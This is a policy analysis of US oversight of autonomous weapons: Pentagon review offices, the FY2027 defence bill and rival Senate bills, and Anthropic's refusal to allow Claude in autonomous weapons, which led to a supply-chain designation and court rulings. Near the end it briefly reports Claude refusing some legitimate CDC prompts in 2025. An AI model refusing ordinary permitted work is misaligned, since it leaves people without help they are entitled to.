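Three months after the deadline, the January 2023 version was still the latest one publicly known, so it is unclear whether a revised directive exists or what it would change. The department could have written one and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Outside proposals mostly concern definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update. CSIS wants officials to treat the whole kill chain, meaning the linked sensors, software and munitions that find and strike a target, as a weapon system. That could widen the reviews considerably, because a targeting program and a drone might each avoid senior approval on their own but form an autonomous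 weapon once connected.

### What each office can block

The **policy officials** have the clearest veto. Every request for approval goes to the under secretary for policy, who takes part in both reviews and supervises the working group of civil servants and officers that prepares them. But the under secretaries are political appointees, their superior can waive the review, and they may have an interest in fielding weapons faster. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, must approve each of these weapons before development, and he is also one of the main advocates of loosening the policy.

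Outsiders cannot tell how often anyone has used the veto. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. Later in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The absence of known refusals could mean that the services drop doubtful projects before they reach the under secretaries, that they design weapons to avoid the review, or that the officials approve whatever they receive.

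**Military lawyers** can hold up a weapon because the directive bars anyone from fielding it until they have reviewed it against domestic and international law. Each service arranges reviews of its own weapons, coordinating with the department's general counsel when senior approval is needed. Lawyers can also attach conditions, such as that a munition be used only far from towns. But they only advise, and the people they advise control their careers. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The law did not change, and there is no public evidence that the dismissals changed the outcome of any weapons review. Still, a military lawyer who has to tell a general that a new weapon is unlawful now has reason to wonder whether doing so will hurt her career.

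Hegseth has also shortened the time lawyers have to review counter-drone weapons. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he asked for legal reviews within 10 days of the lawyers' receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. These rules make it easier to approve a weapon than to refuse one. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons in operations, according to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Lawyers and safety reviewers were the main internal check on much of this equipment, because it shoots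 at drones to protect a base and so would be exempt from senior review.

The Pentagon's **operational testing office** checks whether weapons perform in realistic conditions. Its director can refuse to approve test plans for the largest programmes and for others placed under the office's oversight. The director has no vote in the senior review but supplies much of the evidence for it. The department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. With that cut, the directive would still require rigorous testing of every autonomous weapon, but the services that want to buy the weapons would do more of the testing, with fewer independent staff to check their work.

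The department already struggles to staff this kind of oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 10 officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive makes adherence to the principles and monitoring after deployment conditions for approving an autonomous weapon that uses AI, so a team that cannot show its weapon meets both should fail the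 second review.

**Commanders** have little say over what the department buys, apart from the vice chairman's place in the senior review, but they can refuse to use a weapon they distrust. A combatant commander must employ each weapon in line with its testing, its approval and its operators' training, and may restrict it further. Such restraint lasts only as long as the commander's tour, and it weakens if superiors treat caution as a fault. The September memo told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. That is sensible when a drone is approaching a barracks, but it would be more worrying if Hegseth extended it to weapons that search for targets.

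### The money and the new command

All of these offices face a large increase in the number of weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up to develop and field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly, had $225 million in fiscal year 2026, and the department requested $55 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much. Senator Joni Ernst gave these figures at a hearing on 19 May 2026, according to The Cipher Brief. She said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". When she asked Michael whether anyone had formally reviewed the policy, he answered that it "absolutely needs updating".

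The $55 billion covers far more than autonomous weapons in the directive's sense, since many uncrewed systems are unarmed or remotely piloted. But Ernst had found a real problem. Suppose the department had 50 weapons that needed senior approval, and engineers made substantial changes to each one's software four times a year, which is slow by Ukrainian standards. With two reviews for every change, three busy officials would have to make 400 joint decisions a year. They would probably sign without reading, declare most changes too minor to review, or ask for a waiver.

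On 30 September 2026, at the Marine base in Quantico, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as promising it "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment as well as fight with it. Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, is to have the command ready by 1 October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo published on 3 December set early January for plans to name a leader and December for work with Congress on the command's buying powers. The president can create the command himself, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and its budget and acquisition powers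 may need legislation.

The plan does not repeal any part of the directive, but it changes who produces the evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a 19 October letter in which West and his deputy wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the department buys in quantity. Exercises with real units are a good way to find faults that a contractor's demonstration hides. Combat is a poor way to find faults such as confusing buses with troop carriers, and its results are biased because units count the vehicles they destroy more reliably than the civilians they hit by mistake. The National Law Review also lists a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment together. If the same organisation tests a weapon and wants to deploy it, the independent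 test office matters more, but the department proposed to cut that office's budget.

In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan draws on evidence from Ukraine to describe closer contact between units and manufacturers as an opportunity, though he notes that it still needs safeguards against corruption. This contact is also an opportunity to improve human control over weapons, because a unit that works with engineers every week can ask for a better abort function and get it in the next version, if its commander wants one.

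### The argument over speed

To argue for autonomy, Michael told the Senate that a planned interceptor in space would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys and multiple munitions. He also wants autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and cited lessons from the war with Iran. The unpublished targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Trump's memorandum says that competitors already use autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight.

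The interceptor shows why requiring a person to approve every shot would be a mistake, but the directive has no such requirement, so the example does not show that the directive is too strict. Many missile defences are already exempt from senior review. An interceptor in orbit might not be, because it would strike far from anything it protects, but senior officials would finish their review before the department fielded it, so the review would take up none of the 90 seconds. The review can delay fielding, which is a real disadvantage if China fields its own version in the meantime, and the former official in War on the Rocks thinks misunderstandings of the policy already slow the department down. Clearer guidance would fix those misunderstandings without loosening the policy.

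Critics think the directive was too weak from the start. Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. That critique has become harder to dismiss since the department put part of it into its own doctrine. The revised doctrine states that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines.

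The department and its critics make their best points about different weapons. The department mainly discusses targeting missiles and mines, which are military objects wherever a sensor finds them. Its critics worry most about weapons that would hunt people, or vehicles on a road that civilians also use. Michael himself told the senators that autonomous weapons carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for them. A revision that did so could give interceptors a faster path and keep the full review for weapons that search among civilians. If the department gave every autonomous weapon the faster path, it would be using the case for missile defence to justify much riskier systems.

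### Stronger review without a new law

Hegseth could strengthen the reviews on his own authority. The easiest step would be to publish each year how many weapons the senior officials approved, refused and exempted, and how many received a waiver. These totals would show whether the reviews ever stop a weapon, and an enemy would learn almost nothing from them about any particular one.

The department could limit each waiver of its senior weapons review to a year and report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump's June memorandum already sets these terms for agencies that want to keep contracting with AI companies that breach his policy. The time limit would prevent a waiver granted for an urgent need in one war from becoming permanent.

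Officials who reject a counter-drone weapon must now sign their reasons. The same rule could apply to an under secretary who approves a weapon over a lawyer's or tester's objection. The objection would then stay in the files, where investigators could find it after a bad strike. Superiors would also find it harder to ignore a lawyer if they had to answer her in writing, even if they could still dismiss her.

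The department could reduce the senior officials' workload by defining in advance which software changes count as substantial. Adding people to a weapon's target list should always count, but fixing its battery gauge never would. The June memorandum also requires standard methods for testing AI, which were due in early October 2026. The under secretaries would at least know the error rates they were accepting if those methods required tests among realistic numbers of civilian vehicles and the independent test office had the staff to run them for the new command.

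All of this depends on leaders who have mostly treated review as an obstacle, and a later secretary could reverse it just as quickly. Pressure to keep it is more likely to come from commanders. West has promised that combatant commanders will be able to use the new systems in combat, and each will choose a different mix of them. If a commander refuses any weapon that lacks independent test results, its maker has a commercial reason to want the tests.

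## Congress and the defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Unlike Pentagon officials, Congress can set a rule on autonomous weapons that the next defence secretary cannot rewrite. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a rule into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2027 NDAA* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this annual law sets defence policy and authorises most defence funding. House and Senate negotiators had not published a final version by mid-November, so outsiders could not yet tell which clauses would survive.

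### Statutes, money, reports and hearings

The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, make rules for them and decide what they may spend. A statute is the strongest way to use these powers, since only another statute can undo it. So far, Congress has used statutes on autonomous weapons mostly to keep itself informed. The defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so their members may well know whether the revision that Trump ordered exists. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the act for 2026.

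Congress can stop a weapon by refusing to fund it, while a reporting requirement lets the programme continue. The NDAA only authorises spending, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. In December 1985 Congress barred the Air Force from testing its anti-satellite missile against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from such tests. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988.

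Members also withhold small sums, such as travel money, to get an official's attention, though these are trivial in a budget of more than a trillion dollars. The table of contents of the committee's draft, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists two sections that limit the travel money of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate bill has many travel restrictions that last until officials meet set objectives.

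Hearings produce admissions that the department would not volunteer. When a senator asked him in public, Michael conceded that the directive needs updating. Committees can subpoena witnesses who refuse to come, a power that senators acting alone lack, so they can only write letters. According to Small Wars Journal, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth in June, demanding to know how the new directive would protect the country and its troops from harm by autonomous weapons.

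### What the committee wrote

The committee finished its draft on 10 June. Its central clause adopts the directive's standard and would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The directive never defined "appropriate", and the committee tries to clarify it by listing what a weapon must have.

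**Supervision and termination** come first on that list. Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its attack. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and have a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. These duties are easy to meet on a ship with a crew next to the gun, but much harder on a munition that flies into jamming, because no fail-safe can restore manual control once the radio link is gone. The bill by Senator Mark Kelly from which the committee drew has nearly the same list, but it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor who builds a munition without a radio could argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate. If those phrases end up in the law, the duty to allow supervision will be weakest for weapons that operators cannot reach, where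 it is most needed.

The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and investigators could demand these records after a bad strike. Engineers would have to design munitions to send this data back before impact.

The committee would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. It would also give the operational testing office the job of ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, but Congress decides the budget, so the committee's senators can press their colleagues on the appropriations committees to fund the added work.

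An **incident repository** would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version is modelled on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots report their own mistakes so that others can avoid them. It would also cover cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. Such a repository could catch faults that a weapons test cannot. During the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames old data in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, even a perfectly tested missile would have hit the school, and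 the best chance of preventing the strike was a report of an earlier near miss caused by the same database.

The committee would ban outright the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a **nuclear weapon**". Three Democrats and a Republican, Representative Ken Buck, had sought this ban in 2023. The Pentagon would give up almost nothing, because nobody in the government openly wants a machine to make that decision, and the US and Chinese presidents had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of it. The clause does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning would still make the decision himself, but software that ranked the targets for him would have done much to shape it.

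Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would ban using these technologies to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The article ties the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use.

The same article overstates the draft by calling it a ban on killer robots. The draft prohibits lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the directive's own standard and still allows weapons that select their own targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer similarly write that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's June memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. The provision would stop a secretary from deleting the standard of human judgment, but it would not require a person to approve each strike.

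In its draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the bill directs the department to build an "ecosystem" for using AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) "at scale and speed". It also provides for a new robotics and autonomous systems command. In its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee presents the command as a way to encourage the department "to adopt the future of warfare".

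### The Democratic bills behind it

The committee's language largely follows a bill that Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill. The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

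Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that works without human supervision unless the director of operational testing certified it. This would give the director a veto, whereas under the directive he supplies evidence but has no vote. He would also have to arrange tests by a team that tries to jam and deceive the weapon, and test again after any significant software update. The bill has no waiver for urgent need.

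Kelly's veto has weaknesses, however. It applies only to weapons that work without supervision, so a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a supervision screen, even if the operator could do little with it. The word "significant" is as vague as the directive's "substantially". The president also appoints the director and can dismiss him. Still, an official who must personally sign a certificate has more to lose from a bad weapon than one who only reports on it. By the Arms Control Association's account, the committee made the director responsible for performance, which is not the same as giving him a veto.

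Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed the strictest rule for weapons that lose communications. Under his Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already chosen. Terminal guidance of the kind Ukraine uses would remain legal. Most of the military argument for full autonomy rests on weapons that keep searching for targets after losing their link, so Schiff's rule would limit delegation far more than the committee's list does.

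Schiff's bill would also cover AI that ranks or recommends targets for a weapon, and it would make a named commander accountable for every engagement or class of engagements. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. This rule would make it hard to blame a junior operator for a machine's mistake. But the accountable officer could be a general who never saw the mission plan, and no general can exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over thousands of strikes he knows nothing about.

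The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, concentrates on approval and notice. It lists "high-consequence" uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and the selection of nuclear targets. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to find in writing that each use meets requirements for testing, legal review and record-keeping. The secretary would have to tell the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Fifteen days is enough for a committee to call a hearing. But the notice covers a category of uses, so once the department has announced loitering munitions that attack vehicles, it might not have to announce later models. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also ban AI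 from nuclear targeting, which the committee declined to do.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had her own bill. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's draft protects people in the United States from surveillance less specifically than the other Democratic senators' proposals do.

### Why Republicans took it

The Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language into the base text, the draft that the committee starts from, so supporters did not need a separate vote to add it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe Kelly's part as an amendment that the committee adopted, and both accounts may be correct, each for a different passage. No Republican appears to have explained the decision at length, so the reasons can only be inferred.

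Republicans gave up little by agreeing to a standard that the Pentagon had used since 2012, a review that it already conducted, and a nuclear ban that did not affect its plans. In exchange, they got Democratic authors for a text that calls for much more autonomy. If the Democrats had insisted on Schiff's rule for lost links, the Republican majority would have had to give up weapons that the Pentagon wants to buy, and would probably have refused.

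Some Republicans also had doubts. Joni Ernst, who led the subcommittee on emerging threats, had asked in May whether the directive was keeping up with the department's plans. The president ordered the directive rewritten on 5 June. A senator of either party who worries about the rewrite has a reason to put the old standard into law first. Field sees the House and Senate bills partly as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after the Iran war and the dismissals of senior officers angered members.

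The Senate's rules also help. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a Republican chairman who wants his bill to pass has to include things that Democrats want.

### From committee to conference

That calculation failed in July. The committee had sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it even though it contained his provision. He objected to the $1.15 trillion price and to a president who had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debate, ten short of the 60 votes needed. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, and MeriTalk reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the military action against Iran and the size of the budget. Their party had written the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, but it had bigger concerns, as did most Republicans. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for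 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a last procedural step on 27 July.

The House passed its own version on 22 July in a nearly party-line vote, although the House committee had approved the bill 44–12 with support from its senior Democrat, Adam Smith. MeriTalk reports the floor vote as 219–206, with six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against, while the law firm newsletter Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports it as 216–212. The House bill would set up a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, a framework for deploying AI models quickly. Neither measure sets a standard for human judgment over the use of force, so whether the Senate draft's standard is kept depends on the Senate's negotiators.

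On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. By 12 November they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats. Republicans keep their current majorities until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If the NDAA is not law by that date, the bills expire and the committees start again.

Staff of the two armed services committees began merging the bills in September without waiting for the Senate to pass its version. The law firm Holland & Knight reported in *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 17 November) that the four senior members planned to meet the following week and wanted a compromise within a couple of weeks. The firm expected no floor vote before December. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters that the NDAA and the spending bill would "get resolved at the same time",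 according to Defense Daily. That ties the AI clauses to a dispute over hundreds of billions of dollars.

Holland & Knight's list of major unresolved issues includes the budget, Iran, shipbuilding and the department's name, but not the rules on autonomous weapons. This may mean that both sides regard the rules as settled, in which case they will probably survive, or that the rules are minor enough that negotiators could trade them away. Greenberg Traurig does list the robotics command as unresolved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress in late October to include "robust guardrails" on military AI in the final bill, which suggests that supporters did not take them for granted.

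### Veto, presidential power and enforcement

The president must also sign the completed bill, and Smith has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. Trump vetoed the NDAA for 2021 in his first term, and Congress overrode him with the required two-thirds of both chambers. To override a veto in the new Congress, Democrats would need at least 35 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators, based on the seats they had won by 12 November. A veto over the clauses on human responsibility alone seems unlikely, since Trump would also be rejecting troops' pay and a trillion dollars of spending.

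A president can also sign a bill and then claim that parts of it don't bind him. Presidents of both parties have done this when they thought a law intruded on their power as commander in chief. The claim is weak against a rule on which weapons the department may field, because the Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he defies the expressed will of Congress. The claim is stronger against a rule on how a commander conducts a particular attack. The clauses on design, testing and records are therefore safer from such a claim than those on how the weapons are used. The nuclear ban should be fairly safe too, since it leaves the decision with the president and only stops him from handing it to a machine.

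A court would probably never rule on this. Members of Congress can seldom sue over a law that the president ignores, as the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), and a contractor who profits from a weapon has no reason to sue. Neither Kelly's bill nor the committee's reported text penalizes a secretary who fields a weapon without the required tests. Congress would have to respond through its control of funding, hearings or a refusal to confirm nominees.

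Congressional committees receive much of their information on weapons in classified form, so they cannot tell voters what worries them. The repository Kelly proposes would supply information for a classified briefing twice a year. But his bill would require the testing standards to be published, and it would protect operators who report faults from reprisals. The protection for operators may matter more, because an operator who saw a fault happen is a better source than an official summary.

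Defence companies have mixed interests. Those selling to the new command lose money with every month of testing. Established firms can absorb the cost of testing better than start-ups, and a fixed statute is easier to design for than a directive that may change every year. Interceptor manufacturers have the least to fear, since Kelly's bill expressly allows interceptors with human supervision. The industry has shown little public sign of fighting these clauses, perhaps because the same bill would restrict dividends and share buybacks, a direct threat to its shareholders.

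### What the public thinks

*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) found that 61% of adults surveyed in 28 countries opposed using weapons in war that select and attack targets without human intervention, while 21% were in favour. In the United States, 55% were opposed. Two-thirds of the opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, and about half worried that nobody would be accountable. The campaign against killer robots commissioned the survey, which predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. The question mentioned that the UN was reviewing the weapons' moral implications, which may have pushed some people towards opposition.

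That opposition weakens when people think about rivals. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, gave random groups of Americans different information in survey experiments for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). People were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops. Because the groups were random, the information very probably caused the difference.

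He measured support for the weapons, not for a ban, but the two are close enough that his finding is a warning to anyone who wants a ban. A senator who proposes one starts with majority support, but an opponent can shrink that majority by mentioning China. The committee's approach is much less vulnerable to that argument, because keeping a commander responsible doesn't require giving up a weapon that China has. Polls also don't measure how much people care. The July vote suggests that senators thought Iran and the budget mattered more.

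### What the new majorities can do

Reed, who co-wrote the original bill, is in line to chair the Senate committee in January and will probably write the base text for fiscal year 2028. Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and wants to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations. He could have the under secretaries testify under oath about how many autonomous weapons they have approved, refused or exempted. They might answer only in a closed session, which would give the figures to the committee but not to the public.

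The new majorities will have the most influence over funding. The Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion for drones through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party pass spending with a simple majority in the Senate. The Republicans will lose the votes to do that in January. Their appropriators moved some of the request into the ordinary spending bill, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports only $3 billion extra for the group that develops and buys uncrewed systems. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* quotes Michael on a year without reconciliation money: "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast."

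A smaller budget would slow the purchase of every kind of drone, including those that a person flies, but it would not make the drones still bought any less autonomous. Michael said the department might even respond to a shortage by favouring cheap autonomous weapons over more sophisticated equipment. To limit delegation with money, Congress would have to attach conditions, for example by releasing funds for a munition only after the testing office has certified it. Appropriators can write such a condition every year.

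Democrats cannot pass any of this alone. With 55 Senate seats, they need at least five Republicans to end debate, and Ernst, who raised the problem in public, is leaving the Senate. Coons, the other author, may move to the Foreign Relations Committee, which would take him away from the defence budget. Democrats can refuse to pass a spending bill without their conditions, but they risk blame for a government shutdown during a conflict with Iran.

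Timing is also an obstacle. Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December, so if the current bill expires in January, the committee's standard would be very unlikely to become law before the end of 2027. Hegseth wants his Autonomous Warfare Command ready by 1 October 2027. The command would then choose its first weapons under whatever version of the directive he has signed by then.

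## Anthropic's refusal and the two court rulings

A company that supplies AI to the Pentagon can try to limit how the AI is used by contract, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. A federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of the two statutes he used, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other. Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

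### From the contract to the designations

Much of the public evidence comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out tasks. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on top-secret projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, so both exclusions were in place when the Pentagon bought Claude.

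In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract to buy AI services.

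An "any lawful use" clause permits a great deal, because neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons. The department could put Claude into a weapon that selects its own targets once department officials and lawyers had approved the weapon. If Hegseth loosened the directive, the clause would permit more uses without any change to the contract.

In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two exclusions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could remove the objection to weapons but would probably strengthen the one to surveillance. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply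 held values", so better test results alone might not have ended its objection to weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while the second implies that the government needs it.

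Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

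The formal letter, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order showing that Hegseth made a second determination on 3 March under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. The only analysis behind the § 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

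### What a supplier can enforce in a network it cannot see

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, runs on systems that Anthropic cannot access. The company cannot read the prompts or see the risk scores that a monitoring tool assigns them, and the tool cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore a purely contractual limit, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. If an officer used Claude to select targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would learn of it only if somebody told the company. It could then sue or end the contract, but the strikes would already have happened, and secrecy might defeat the lawsuit. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because a full trial would have exposed military secrets.

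A contract still influences people who intend to keep it. A Pentagon lawyer who hears of a prohibited use can cite the clause, and a contractor that builds software on Claude won't want to lose its own agreement. The department fought hard over the two exclusions, which suggests that it didn't plan to ignore them.

Anthropic can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals work without any connection to the company. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

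Trained refusals, however, are an imprecise way to enforce the limit that Anthropic wanted. Suppose a program prompts Claude to rank a list of 40 vehicles as targets. If an officer then decides on each strike, Claude has only provided decision support, but if a drone acts directly on the ranking, Claude has become part of an autonomous weapon. The prompt may be identical in both cases, so Claude cannot tell them apart. Training Claude to refuse all such requests would block ordinary staff work, while allowing them would also let the drone use Claude's rankings. The department and its cloud providers test every model before using it, so they would probably notice a blanket refusal, but they might miss one that occurs only in rare circumstances.

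Withholding service mainly affects which models the department can get in the future. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has installed it. That model stays the same until the department tests and installs a new one trained by Anthropic. Anthropic can decline to supply the new model, and AI advances fast enough that the old one would soon be second-rate. That only hurts a customer without good alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of his order. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

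Even a perfectly enforced refusal would leave many autonomous weapons unaffected. The software that recognises vehicles for drones in Ukraine runs on boards costing about $100 and does not need a large language model. Claude would matter more in software that turns intelligence into target lists or coordinates many weapons at once.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A company excluded under § 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation and the two February orders in Lin's court in San Francisco.

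On 26 March Lin suspended all three measures with a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace". She confirmed it on 27 August in a 59-page final ruling.

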